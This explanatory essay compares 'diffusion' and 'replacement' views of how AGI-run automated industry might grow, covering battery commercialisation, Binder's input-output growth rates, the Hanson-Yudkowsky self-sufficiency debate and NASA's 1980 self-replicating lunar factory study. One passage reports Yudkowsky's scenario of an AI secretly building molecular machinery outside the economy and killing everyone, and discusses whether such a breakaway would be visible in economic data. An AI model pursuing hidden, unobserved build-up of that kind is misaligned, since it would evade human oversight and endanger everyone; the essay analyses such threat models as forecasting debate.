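# Would advanced AI replace the existing economy or work through it? How fast new production could displace human-built infrastructure

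## Two pictures of production after advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, including controlling robots, at a competitive cost. Economists, computer scientists and forecasters disagree about what it would do to physical production, which includes making steel, food, buildings, vehicles and electricity. Some expect it to spread through existing factories, firms and customers, as electricity and computers did. Others expect AI-controlled machines to build more machines and factories until today's industry is a small part of a much larger one. Even if the two camps agreed on how capable the AI will be, they could still disagree about what has to happen to turn a good design into a large quantity of finished goods.

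Suppose a laboratory makes a battery cell that stores 50% more energy per kilogram than the cells in today's cars. In the diffusion picture, named after the economists' term for the spread of a technology among its users, the inventors must then find investors, a plant, suppliers, permits and customers before the cell matters to anybody. In the replacement picture, an AI designs the cell along with the kilns, coating machines and robots that will produce it, and builds the product and its factory together.

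### The ordinary route from invention to product

Such a battery more or less exists already. Typical lithium-ion cells store at most about 250 watt-hours per kilogram. Factorial Energy, a Massachusetts company, claims 391, which is 56% more, for a cell in which a solid replaces most or all of the usual flammable liquid (Pasternack, *Solid-state batteries have been just around the corner for decades*, 2026). A Mercedes has driven 1,205 kilometres on Factorial's cells without stopping, but carmakers are still testing them.

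The history of a rival, QuantumScape in California, shows why development takes so long. The company has worked on a ceramic version for 15 years and run up an accumulated deficit of more than $3.9 billion. Its researchers used computer simulations to find a suitable ceramic, but making it in quantity was a bigger problem. A pilot line makes about 1,000 cells a day, while a car-battery factory has to make 100,000 or more. At that volume, flaws in the ceramic that nobody could see on the pilot line start to cause failures. QuantumScape plans to license its design rather than build the large factory itself. It works with the manufacturers Corning and Murata, and can draw up to $131 million over two years from Volkswagen's battery subsidiary if it meets agreed milestones. Battery developers can also lose customers. After the US government cut its support for electric cars in 2025, several carmakers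 working with the two companies cancelled models and factory plans. Pasternack counts at least 14 Western battery start-ups that have failed since January 2025 while trying to move from a pilot line to mass production.

Factorial instead designed its cell to suit equipment that battery makers already own. This is a small example of the diffusion picture, because existing equipment affects which inventions go forward.

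Other energy technologies move slowly too. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, tracks 640 of them on a scale of maturity that runs from tested concept through large prototype, demonstration and market launch to wide use. According to the IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026), only 3% moved up two levels in five years. About 115 are on sale but hardly used, and almost 80 of those had reached the market more than five years earlier. Users, regulators and lenders need time to gain confidence in a new product, which usually costs more at first than its competitors. But around half of the little-used technologies involve hydrogen, carbon capture or energy use in buildings, where the main attraction is often low emissions, which buyers do not value much. The figures are therefore weaker evidence of how fast a product would spread if buyers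 clearly preferred it.

There is a longer record for products that succeeded. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, traced 13 technologies from the first laboratory test to widespread use, which they defined as the year when the number in use reached a fifth of its peak. This took a median of 32 years, with the flat-screen television taking 20 and the car 69. The median time was 18 years both before market introduction and from then up to widespread use, so an AI that sped up only the research would leave much of the wait. The sample contains no failures because the researchers chose technologies that had caught on and left good records.

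### A producer that builds its own factories

The replacement picture shortens these waits by removing most of the parties who cause them. It depends on an automated sector, a part of production that runs without human labour and can build more of itself. This sector would be its own main customer, so a better battery would go straight into its own vehicles and power stores. Its owners would not need outside investors, because they could put its output back into construction. If the sector also smelted its own metal and made its own kilns, they would not have to wait for suppliers. They would still have to wait for permits, for as long as governments could enforce them.

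Some versions of this picture are much bolder than others. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes no new technology beyond AGI itself. He imagines robots running factories like today's, with growth coming from robots building more robots and factories. His automated sector starts by working through the existing economy, where its investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. He differs from the diffusion camp in thinking that this stage will end sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes further and raises the possibility of useful robots that copy themselves as fast as fruit flies breed, in which case industry as a whole might double at similar intervals.

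### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

Saying that the existing economy would become irrelevant can mean that new producers would stop buying from it, that it would shrink to a small share of total output, perhaps without producing any less, or that owners would scrap or build over its physical plant. People often conflate these claims, but any one can be true without the other two.

In a hypothetical town, ten workshops together make 100 tonnes of machinery a year, and a newcomer opens an automated factory outside the town.

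- The works makes every part of its own machines but turns out only one tonne a year. It has no need of the town as a supplier. The town still accounts for 99% of output, and nobody has a reason to close a workshop.
- The works has grown to 9,900 tonnes a year, but each of its machines contains a bearing that only one old workshop can make. The town's share is now 1%. All ten workshops are still busy, and a fire in one of them would stop the newcomer's expansion.
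- The works is small and buys most of its parts in town. Meanwhile the ten owners pull down their old buildings and put up better ones, as owners do in any economy. The old plant has gone, but the firms, their customers and their trade carry on, and the town still makes nearly everything.

So showing that the works could supply itself would not establish how fast it will grow, and fast growth would not by itself mean that any old building must go. The existing economy's share also depends on how output is measured. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into money, arguing that mass production by machines would upset the prices used for any conversion. He also expects services performed by people to become expensive relative to manufactured goods. The existing economy could therefore shrink to a tiny share of the world's output by weight while keeping a much larger share of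 its spending.

### Why a shortage of workers limits growth today

Following where a year's output goes helps explain how an automated sector could grow so much faster than present industry. Binder sets out the categories in a more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Intermediate inputs are used up in making other goods, as steel is in making a car and electricity is in smelting the steel. Capital goods, such as lathes, help to make things for years, and all the capital goods in existence at one time make up the capital stock. They wear out or go out of date, which economists call depreciation, so a haulier whose truck wears out must buy another just to maintain the same capacity. Households consume the rest of the output, such as food.

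Investment is the part of output that goes into capital goods, and the stock grows only by what remains after replacement. Suppose an economy has a capital stock worth 300 and makes 100 of finished goods a year. People consume 80 and invest 20. If 15 of that replaces worn-out equipment, the stock rises by 5, or under 2%. Had people consumed nothing, it would have risen by 85, or 28%. (These are round numbers for illustration. A serious estimate has to track which goods the economy makes, because a cake factory cannot turn out lathes.)

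Real economies are near the slow end of that range. By Binder's account, people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces capital that wears out. This is partly because people are impatient, but also because extra capital adds little without workers to use it. A bakery with ten ovens and ten bakers gains little from a twentieth oven, and a country that doubled its factories would have nobody to staff the new ones. Firms can order more machines, but the number of workers is more or less fixed. In standard growth theory, lasting growth in the richest countries therefore depends on new ideas that raise output per worker.

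AGI would change this by turning labour into a capital good. Factories make robots and computer chips just as they make lathes, so an automated sector could build both a new plant and the machines to staff it. The sector could then reinvest its output in further building without running short of labour, and growth would compound. This assumes full automation, meaning that machines can do every task needed to make more machines.

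### Growth rates and doubling times

Estimates of compound growth come sometimes as a yearly rate and sometimes as a doubling time, the period in which a quantity doubles. At a continuous growth rate *g* per year, a quantity has doubled once *g* multiplied by the elapsed years equals the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.693. So:

doubling time in years = 0.693 / *g*

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives 0.79 per year as one of its central estimates of the continuous growth rate for a fully automated economy that runs its plants day and night. At that rate, output doubles in 0.693/0.79 = 0.88 years, or about ten and a half months. After a full year, output is about 2.2 times its starting level, an increase of more than 79%, because the additions themselves grow during the year.

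For comparison, the economist Robin Hanson estimated in *Dreams of Autarky* (2001) that the world economy had doubled about every fifteen years over roughly the previous century, a continuous growth rate of 0.046 per year. Before the industrial revolution, by his estimate, it doubled around every thousand years.

### Machines, hands and the life of a plant

The two pictures also make different assumptions about equipment, including its size. In the diffusion picture, plants are large, costly and tied to particular suppliers, as they are today. Binder assumes the same machines and changes only who operates them. Bolder forecasters expect much smaller machinery that copies itself quickly. The most extreme proposal is atomically precise manufacturing, in which machinery would build objects by placing molecules exactly where a design requires. According to Hanson, the engineer Eric Drexler first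 described it as tiny self-reproducing factories much like bacteria, and later as general-purpose factories the size of a refrigerator.

The two pictures also differ on the need for human labor. On the diffusion picture, people go on installing, supervising and repairing for a long time, even as their jobs change. The replacement picture needs machines that can take over all of that work, though they need not look like people. *Toward deep automation*, from Drexler's newsletter, divides the human role in production into seeing, thinking and moving things by hand, and dismisses as cartoonish the idea that humanoid robots will simply stand in for factory workers. Binder, too, expects many tools that people now hold to be mounted directly on robot arms.

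The long working life of plants can also slow change. Power stations last several decades, which Gross and colleagues give as one possible reason why new ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years to reach widespread use, against 27 for consumer products and other energy-using equipment. If owners wait for old plants to wear out, new ones replace them only at that pace. This delay matters less in a very fast-growing economy. If capacity doubles every ten and a half months, it grows about a thousandfold in nine years. A power station built at the start to last forty years would still have more than three-quarters of its life left, but its share of total capacity would have fallen to about a thousandth of its initial level. In Forethought's 2026 podcast interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder says such an economy would favour cheap, disposable infrastructure.

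The main proponents of the diffusion picture are Hanson and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They expect AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades", as Narayanan puts it in his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*. The economists Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), also lean towards slower change, because they expect tasks that stay scarce to restrain growth. Binder, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky take the other side. Yudkowsky argued with Hanson over whether a small group with advanced enough machinery could do without the rest of the world's suppliers.

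## Whether a new producer could do without outside suppliers

An automated sector that bought nothing from the existing economy could grow as fast as its own machines allowed, but one that relied on outside suppliers would sometimes have to wait for them. Hanson thinks relying on others for supplies made the modern world rich. He wrote *Dreams of Autarky* (autarky is economic self-sufficiency) because he thought people who expect drastic technological change tend to forget this.

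Hanson points out that cells make most of what they need, as did most small tribes until a few centuries ago. Towns, regions and countries then grew rich by making a few things and importing the rest, often from very far away. Specialists who work near each other get so much better at their trade that the gain far outweighs the cost of transport. Hanson suspects that futurists are still thinking of self-sufficient tribes when they imagine, say, a space colony. European farmers could settle in the Americas because a farm met most of its own needs and European methods worked there. A space colony could import only a tiny fraction of its materials, so it would need a nearly complete economy of its own. Self-sufficient settlements in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build, but hardly anyone wants to build them.

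Hanson accepts that a self-sufficient factory is physically possible but doubts that it would be profitable. Better technology helps small producers that work alone, but it also helps small producers that trade with others, and those are already well ahead. A factory that needed 500 bearings a year and made them itself would have to own grinding machines, a hardening furnace and gauges that stood idle most of the time. A bearing company keeps the same equipment busy for thousands of customers and learns from every batch. But the factory's disadvantage shrinks as it grows, and an automated sector the size of a national economy could keep its own bearing plants fully occupied. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest against a small group that breaks away early, one of the scenarios he was attacking.

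Hanson also thought that cheap machinery would save less than people supposed. When he wrote, about 15% of GDP went on manufacturing and about 5% on the physical capital for it. He expected atomically precise manufacturing to directly lower only the cost of that capital. If the capital became free and nothing else changed, the same resources would produce about 5% more, a one-time gain. Lowering the other costs of manufacturing would require a factory that could take any product design, build the plant to make it, and handle quality control, waste and recovery from errors without help. He thought this would require artificial intelligence "far more advanced than we presently possess".

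AGI would by definition supply most of that missing intelligence. The 5% figure is also a share of one year's spending, so it doesn't measure how much output would grow if cheap machines built more machines year after year. Hanson's point about specialisation doesn't depend on either assumption and is harder to answer.

### Keeping the gains inside

Yudkowsky made the case for self-sufficiency in "Total Nano Domination", an essay from his 2008 blog debate with Hanson. Computers help engineers design better computers, so he asked why no company or country had used an early lead in computing to pull further and further ahead. He answered that they all depended on suppliers. A company with excellent programming tools still buys its processors from Intel and its electricity from a utility. It cannot improve the chips or make the power cheaper, so its tools speed up only its own part of the work.

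A factory that made its own parts and energy would not have this problem. If it found a better way to make solar cells, it would have cheaper power for building machines, including the machines that make solar cells. The owner would keep the gains from each improvement and from the further improvements it made possible. Yudkowsky expected this of molecular factories rather than car plants, because a machine that builds from atoms is surrounded by an endless supply of identical parts. Whether such machines are feasible is a separate dispute, but the reasoning applies to any sector that contains its own supply chain, whatever the size of its machines.

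His example was a battery improved by 50% in the laboratory, which today might never reach mass production. If factories could rebuild everything at once, a head of defence might have five minutes before all of a rival's weapons carried the new battery.

Yudkowsky conceded that self-copying technology could arrive gradually. Machines can make 25%, 90% or even 99% of themselves and still need an expensive chip that they can't make. If 25 countries were racing, they would pass through these stages at roughly similar times, and none would suddenly have self-copying machines. He also thought that design and debugging might remain difficult after manufacturing had become easy. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it takes millions of them to make software work. A country with self-copying robots would still have to design its weapons.

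Hanson answered by reposting parts of his older essay. He also thought that people had drawn the wrong lesson from the personal computer. The Seasteading Institute's *Local production (not always)* quotes him as writing, "There is no general law of increasingly local production". He noted that computing itself was becoming less local.

### What one missing part does

Even if a factory can make 99% of itself, how far it can grow still depends on how much of the remaining 1% outside suppliers can deliver.

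Suppose that every tonne of new machinery contains a fixed share *s* of some part the sector cannot make, and that outside suppliers deliver *m* tonnes of this part a year. Then:

most new machinery the sector can build in a year = *m* / *s*

If an imported part makes up 1% of new machinery by weight, each tonne of the part supports 100 tonnes of machinery. Suppose the sector starts with 1,000 tonnes of machinery, could double that every year, and can buy up to 1,000 tonnes of the part annually. Ignoring wear, it needs only 10 tonnes in the first year and does not reach the limit until the eighth.

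| Year | Parts needed to double (tonnes) | Parts available (tonnes) | Machinery at year's end (tonnes) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 640 | 1,000 | 128,000 | 100% |
| 8 | 1,280 | 1,000 | 228,000 | 78% |
| 9 | 2,280 | 1,000 | 328,000 | 44% |
| 10 | 3,280 | 1,000 | 428,000 | 30% |

From the eighth year on, the sector adds only 100,000 tonnes a year, so its growth rate keeps falling and is below 9% by year 18. If a tenth of the machinery also wears out every year, growth stops at a million tonnes, because by then every imported part goes into a replacement. If the suppliers instead expand by 5% a year, the sector eventually grows by 5% a year too, however fast the rest of its machinery could multiply.

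So a sector can become enormous while it still depends on the old economy. A smaller import share raises the limit on the sector's size but doesn't remove it. Cutting the share from 1% to 0.1% raises the limit tenfold, and a sector that doubles every year would reach the new limit only about three years and four months after the old one.

The calculation's weak assumption is that each machine needs a fixed amount of the part. A shortage would raise the part's price, and engineers would design machines that used less of it. The sector could also stockpile the part early, pay its suppliers to expand, or learn to make the part itself. The calculation is best read as a deadline for finding a substitute, which in the example comes after seven years of unhindered growth. Yudkowsky's remarks about debugging suggest that the time could be tight for a very difficult part.

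### Chips and the machines that print them

Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for the last part a new producer would still have to buy from outside. They weigh very little, every robot needs some kind of chip, and few companies can make the best ones. In an online argument about how suddenly advanced AI would change the world (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky remarked that it is hard to get a chip with 50% better transistors before TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, does. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected that a real AI boom would greatly expand chipmaking and drive up the price of its inputs. An automated sector would then have to compete with data centres for chips.

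The tools for making chips are even scarcer. A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and one Dutch company, ASML, dominates the supply of machines for the finest patterns. This limit is less severe than a limit on chips, because a lithography machine prints chips for years, while a chip goes into only one robot. If chipmakers had 200 of these machines and received 50 more each year (round numbers for illustration), chip output would rise by a quarter in the first year and a fifth in the second. It would take four years to double, then eight more to double again. A sector that made its own chips on bought lithography machines would therefore have a growing supply of chips, but the growth would not compound. If it also built the lithography machines, and bought only the tools that polish their mirrors, the limit would loosen further. Growth becomes fully compound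 only when nothing essential comes from outside, or when the outsiders' output compounds as well.

The sector could avoid part of the problem in motors and sensors, where coarser chips made on older equipment are good enough. Such chips would be harder to use for the AI that runs the robots. A more promising option is to have AGI staff ASML and its suppliers, just as it staffs a robot plant. The sector would not have to reinvent lithography, because it could automate the firms that already do it. It might then consist of thousands of specialised plants that traded with one another and needed little from anyone else. This would be consistent with Hanson's case for specialisation and still allow the compounding growth Yudkowsky describes. But the sector would be very large, and its owners would have had to assemble it through the existing economy.

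### A factory designed to copy itself

The best-known study of whether a complete producer could be small concerned the Moon, where freight is so expensive that self-sufficiency is appealing. In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought a team to the University of Santa Clara to study a lunar factory that would reproduce itself. The results appeared in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982).

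The design starts with a 100-ton "seed", very roughly the cargo of four Apollo missions. Mining robots dig up lunar soil, and a chemical plant separates it into useful materials. One section makes these into parts, another assembles the parts, and a roof of solar cells provides power. The seed produces 100 tons of its own components a year. At that rate, Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated, output could reach about a million tons a year after ten years. After 18 years it could exceed 4 billion tons a year, roughly humanity's industrial output at the time.

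These totals assume a copying time of one year, which the team chose as a trial value. They also assume that all the machines work together on each new unit, so that it starts to help as soon as possible. If each seed instead built one copy of itself a year, the year-18 figure in Freitas and Gilbreath's table would be 13 million tons.

The team asked whether the factory could supply all the matter, energy and information needed to build itself, a condition engineers call closure. They estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits easily on a memory stick. Supplying all the matter was harder. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had put the self-sufficiency share, the fraction of its own parts and inputs that a system can make, at 90–96%, but those studies concerned particular products, not factories that copied themselves. Parts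 the factory couldn't make would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

For its own estimate, the team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of finished machinery. For any one element:

soil needed = share of the element in the machinery / (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, and the team assumed that the plant would recover 93% of each element. If machinery were half iron, each kilogram of it would therefore require 0.5 / (0.132 × 0.93), or about 4 kilograms of soil. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so if the machinery were just 1% copper, each kilogram would require almost 750 kilograms of soil. The same soil can yield several elements in turn, so the total depends on whichever element requires the most soil.

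| Materials the factory uses | Number of elements | Soil for complete self-sufficiency (kg per kg of product) |
|---|---|---|
| Those of US industry | 84 | 2,984 |
| Average US resource use, without fuels | 28 | 1,631 |
| The lunar factory's own simplified list | 18 | 45 |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil could supply more than 90% of the materials by weight. Nearly all the digging beyond that was for the last few percent, so the team suggested that making 90–95% on site and importing the rest might be cheaper.

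That advice fits badly with the growth projections. A factory that produced a million tons of new machinery a year and imported 5% of that mass would need 50,000 tons of vitamin parts annually, or about 2,000 Apollo cargoes. To grow exponentially to that size on the Moon, a factory would have to make much closer to 100% of its machinery locally.

The team did find a way to get closer, which was to do without the rare elements. According to *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the study, a factory that extracted all 84 industrial elements might take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, and leaving out the rare ones could cut this time by as much as a factor of a thousand. Sulphuric acid plants, for instance, have traditionally used platinum or vanadium as a catalyst, but iron oxide also works. The factory would make nitric acid by passing air through an electric spark, an eighteenth-century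 method that yields 2.5% at best and that industry on Earth avoids because it wastes so much energy. Redesign can remove the need for a missing input, but the substitute may be much less efficient, as Hanson would predict.

All these percentages describe chemical elements, and making a computer takes much more than pure silicon and aluminium. For finished parts, the team had only the general argument that all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, so a finite set of machines can make them all. That is true, as the world economy shows, but a finite set can still be very large. Suppose a factory begins with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires equipment that adds, on average, 0.9 new kinds. The list then grows to 1,000 / (1 − 0.9), or 10,000. At 0.99 it reaches 100,000, and at 1 it grows without limit. Nobody on the team knew the real figure, and Freitas and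 Gilbreath stated that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

Later designers have mostly tried to approach self-sufficiency in stages. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) proposed a lunar industry that at first makes only some of its own equipment and gradually takes over the rest. They estimated that it would need as little as 12 tonnes from Earth over about 20 years. Ellery's design for self-replicating lunar machines limits the range of materials and parts to keep the problem manageable, but still imports salt from Earth. These are models and plans, so they show only that engineers can imagine a small, complete producer. The Moon is also a poor guide to how hard it would be to build one on Earth, where ores are rich and cheap transport makes it less urgent to replace the last import. The difficult inputs for an automated sector on Earth would be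 products that are hard to manufacture, such as chips, rather than raw materials.

### Would the world's accounts show it coming?

If an automated sector needs the old economy's parts, it has to buy them, and its growth will show up in other firms' sales. A producer that needed no outside suppliers could stay small and unnoticed, then suddenly become very large. Yudkowsky and Christiano had a similar disagreement in 2021, although theirs was about AI in general.

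Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3–4% he gave as normal at the time. He reasons that before anyone has an extremely powerful AI, somebody will have one that is slightly worse. If an AI could take off in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and companies would already have used it because so much money was at stake. He expects early AI to help produce solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, among other things. Some governments might obstruct this, but he thinks it unlikely that all would.

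Yudkowsky expects GDP to stay on trend until an AI builds its own molecular machinery outside the normal economy and kills everyone soon afterwards. He thinks regulation and bureaucracy will prevent faster growth before then. He told Christiano that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years. Designing vaccines faster would therefore hardly help, and AI couldn't build houses where the law forbids them. He also thinks some changes have thresholds. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but at 1.001 times it grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations. Similarly, an AI slightly too weak to improve itself might have almost no economic effect, and the next one might have an overwhelming effect.

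His examples are more persuasive for vaccines and houses than for chips and solar panels, which manufacturers can make in any country that allows it. The missing-part calculation also counts against him, because an AI with a 1% import share could not grow very large without placing orders that its suppliers would notice. His scenario needs a producer that is both small and essentially complete, and the 1980 team could not say how small a complete producer could be. Molecular machinery might meet both requirements, if it can be built at all. With ordinary machinery, Christiano's account is easier to believe.

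Even Christiano's version might give little warning. In an example from *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, AI can replace people perfectly and its output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then comes as AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Working backwards, and holding human output at 1, gives these figures:

| Year | AI output at year's end | Total output | Growth in the year |
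|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output roughly doubles over the first four years, as Christiano predicts. But growth stays below 10% until the third year, and by the fifth year, output is doubling.

Christiano proposed 10% growth in world output in one year as a possible test, and thought it very likely to happen before any catastrophe. Such growth is compatible with Yudkowsky's view, but he agreed that it would look like the start of Christiano's scenario if AI had clearly caused it and it was not a rebound from a bad year, such as a pandemic. Another test is whether AI revenue and investment both reach trillions of dollars before any catastrophe, as Christiano expected. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model, but later accepted that AGI might emerge from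 a crowded and profitable industry.

Early evidence in Yudkowsky's favour is harder to find. Christiano complained that a bet between them could not pay out for Yudkowsky until the end of the world. Years of ordinary growth would fit Yudkowsky's view, but would equally fit that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to take decades. Data on what automated factories buy would be more informative. If they were buying a steadily smaller share of their parts from outside suppliers, and were ceasing to buy even the last few items, a breakaway would be becoming possible even while GDP looked normal.

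## How fast industrial machinery could reproduce itself with present methods

An automated sector that no longer had to wait for outside suppliers could grow only as fast as its machines could make more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe a very simple model of this. Once machines can do all the work of building machines:

growth rate = *s* × *A* − *d*

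Here *A* is the number of machines that one machine builds in a year, *s* is the share of output that the owners reinvest, and *d* is the share of machines that wear out each year. If each machine builds 0.9 others a year and a tenth of the machines wear out, then with all output reinvested the stock grows at 0.8 per year and doubles in about ten months. If the owners reinvest only half, the rate falls to 0.35 and doubling takes two years.

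Finding *A* is the hard part because *A* depends on the whole supply chain. A lathe can cut parts for another lathe, but it needs steel, electricity and a building, which other machines have to provide.

### A two-industry example

Suppose an economy has only a machine factory and a power company. Both use machines from the factory, and the factory uses all the power.

- To make 100 machines a year, the works needs 45 machines of its own and 20 units of power.
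- To supply 20 units of power a year, the power company needs 80 machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

The economy has 125 machines and makes 100 new ones each year. Of these, 12.5 are replacements and 87.5 are for expansion, so the stock grows at 87.5/125 = 0.70 per year and doubles in almost exactly one year. If the works could buy unlimited power from outside, it would need only 45 machines to make 100 a year, so it would grow at 2.1 per year and double in under four months. The whole economy grows more slowly because almost two-thirds of its machines make power.

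Growth also depends on how the machines are divided. With 80 machines in the factory and 45 at the power company, there would be only enough power to make 56 machines a year, so growth would start at half the maximum rate.

For any number of industries, the condition is that for every good *i*:

*x*ᵢ ≥ Σⱼ (*a*ᵢⱼ + *d*ᵢⱼ + *g* × *k*ᵢⱼ) × *x*ⱼ

Industry *j* produces *x*ⱼ a year. For each unit of that output, it uses up *a*ᵢⱼ of good *i*, needs another *d*ᵢⱼ to replace worn-out equipment, and holds a stock of *k*ᵢⱼ as equipment and buildings. To grow at rate *g*, it must add *g* × *k*ᵢⱼ to that stock each year. The self-reproduction rate is the largest *g* at which some mix of outputs supplies enough of every good for current use, replacement and growth. In the example, this requires 100 ≥ 12.5 + 125*g* for machines, so the largest *g* is again 0.70. Economists also call this rate the von Neumann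 growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it.

### Binder's calculation from US data

In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. According to Binder, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The US government still compiles such tables from a survey of businesses every five years, and the latest detailed set covers 2017.

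*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies von Neumann's method to 398 industries in the 2017 tables. Binder uses separate government records for each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year, and structures 2–4%. He adds public roads, water systems and power utilities, which raise the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

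He then replaces the workers with robots. A robot body costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock, so it does the work of about four full-time employees. The AI that controls it runs on a data-centre server with eight AI chips. Each server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling, and can replace about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that a million billion operations per second might be enough to match a human brain.

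The growth rate also depends on how many hours the plants run. Binder considers plants running as they do now, at full capacity within their existing shifts, and on an "emergency" schedule of day and night operation with breaks for maintenance. He also includes a theoretical maximum in which nothing stops. The table gives annual growth rates, and each row includes the adjustments in the rows above it.

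| | Current use | Full capacity | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at central costs | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

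Using central cost estimates for robots and computing, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at current rates of machine use and in about ten and a half months on the emergency schedule. Binder expects a robot economy to run between that schedule and the theoretical maximum. His table leaves out the extra wear that running machines around the clock might cause. If all wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate on the emergency schedule would be only about 0.025 lower.

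The cost of robots makes surprisingly little difference. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Making both robots and computing free would raise the emergency rate only from 0.79 to about 0.85. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robots make up just 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction rises from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

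If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times the computing, the growth rate would fall by about two-fifths, to 0.33 a year at current use and 0.46 on the emergency schedule. Doubling would still take only 2.1 or 1.5 years, respectively. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not affect growth "significantly", which understates a fall of this size. Carlsmith's range for the computing needed to match the brain goes up to a hundred times the central value, well beyond the tenfold increase tested here.

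Other rich countries give broadly similar results to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries, then excluded Britain and Ireland because their figures were unreliable. Results for the rest ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. Older American tables give faster rates, because industry used to employ more people and fewer machines for the same output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that the rate has more than halved since 1947, which is one reason to expect that redesigned methods could be faster than present ones.

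### Ore and fuel

Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment and buildings would require mining about as much again. The average copper content of ore has fallen from 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder estimates that doubling the economy would push miners to ore with 0.37% copper, and producing a tonne of metal would then take 1.4 times as much equipment as it does today. If the economy grew tenfold, the ore would contain 0.15% copper and each tonne would take 3.3 times as much equipment. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times more energy.

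Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment before that point. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one but weighs half as much. Iron, which a fast-growing economy would need most, is plentiful. Binder calculates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year over the first several doublings.

Trammell and Korinek treat the problem more abstractly by adding a fixed supply of land to their model. If land receives a constant 5% of income, ten times as many machines produce 8.9 times as much, so output per machine falls by 11%. With a thousand times as many machines, it falls by 29%. Without better technology, growth would eventually stop, but the first few doublings would take hardly any longer.

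Oil is a more serious limit. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building today's capital stock took some 500 billion barrels. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, including the fuel it burned while growing. Natural gas would last until the economy was perhaps eight to ten times its present size. There is enough coal for much more growth, but burning it would be catastrophic for the climate.

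A growing automated sector would therefore probably have to switch to electricity. Binder tests this by replacing the entire power supply with a single technology, at costs projected for 2030 and with plants built on the emergency schedule.

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels as now | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 |
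| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 |

Solar panels and reactors slow growth because they require more capital per unit of electricity. In the two-industry example, doubling the machines needed for each unit of power would cut the growth rate from 0.70 to 0.39. The solar result is rather optimistic, since four hours of battery storage will not last through a winter night and Binder leaves out new transmission lines.

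### Construction time and consumption

A half-built factory produces nothing, and this costs more in a fast-growing economy. For a single industry that reinvests everything:

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*)

Here *r* is the growth rate without any delay and *L* is the construction lag in years. If *r* is 0.8, a lag of six months lowers growth to 0.59, and a lag of two years lowers it to 0.38.

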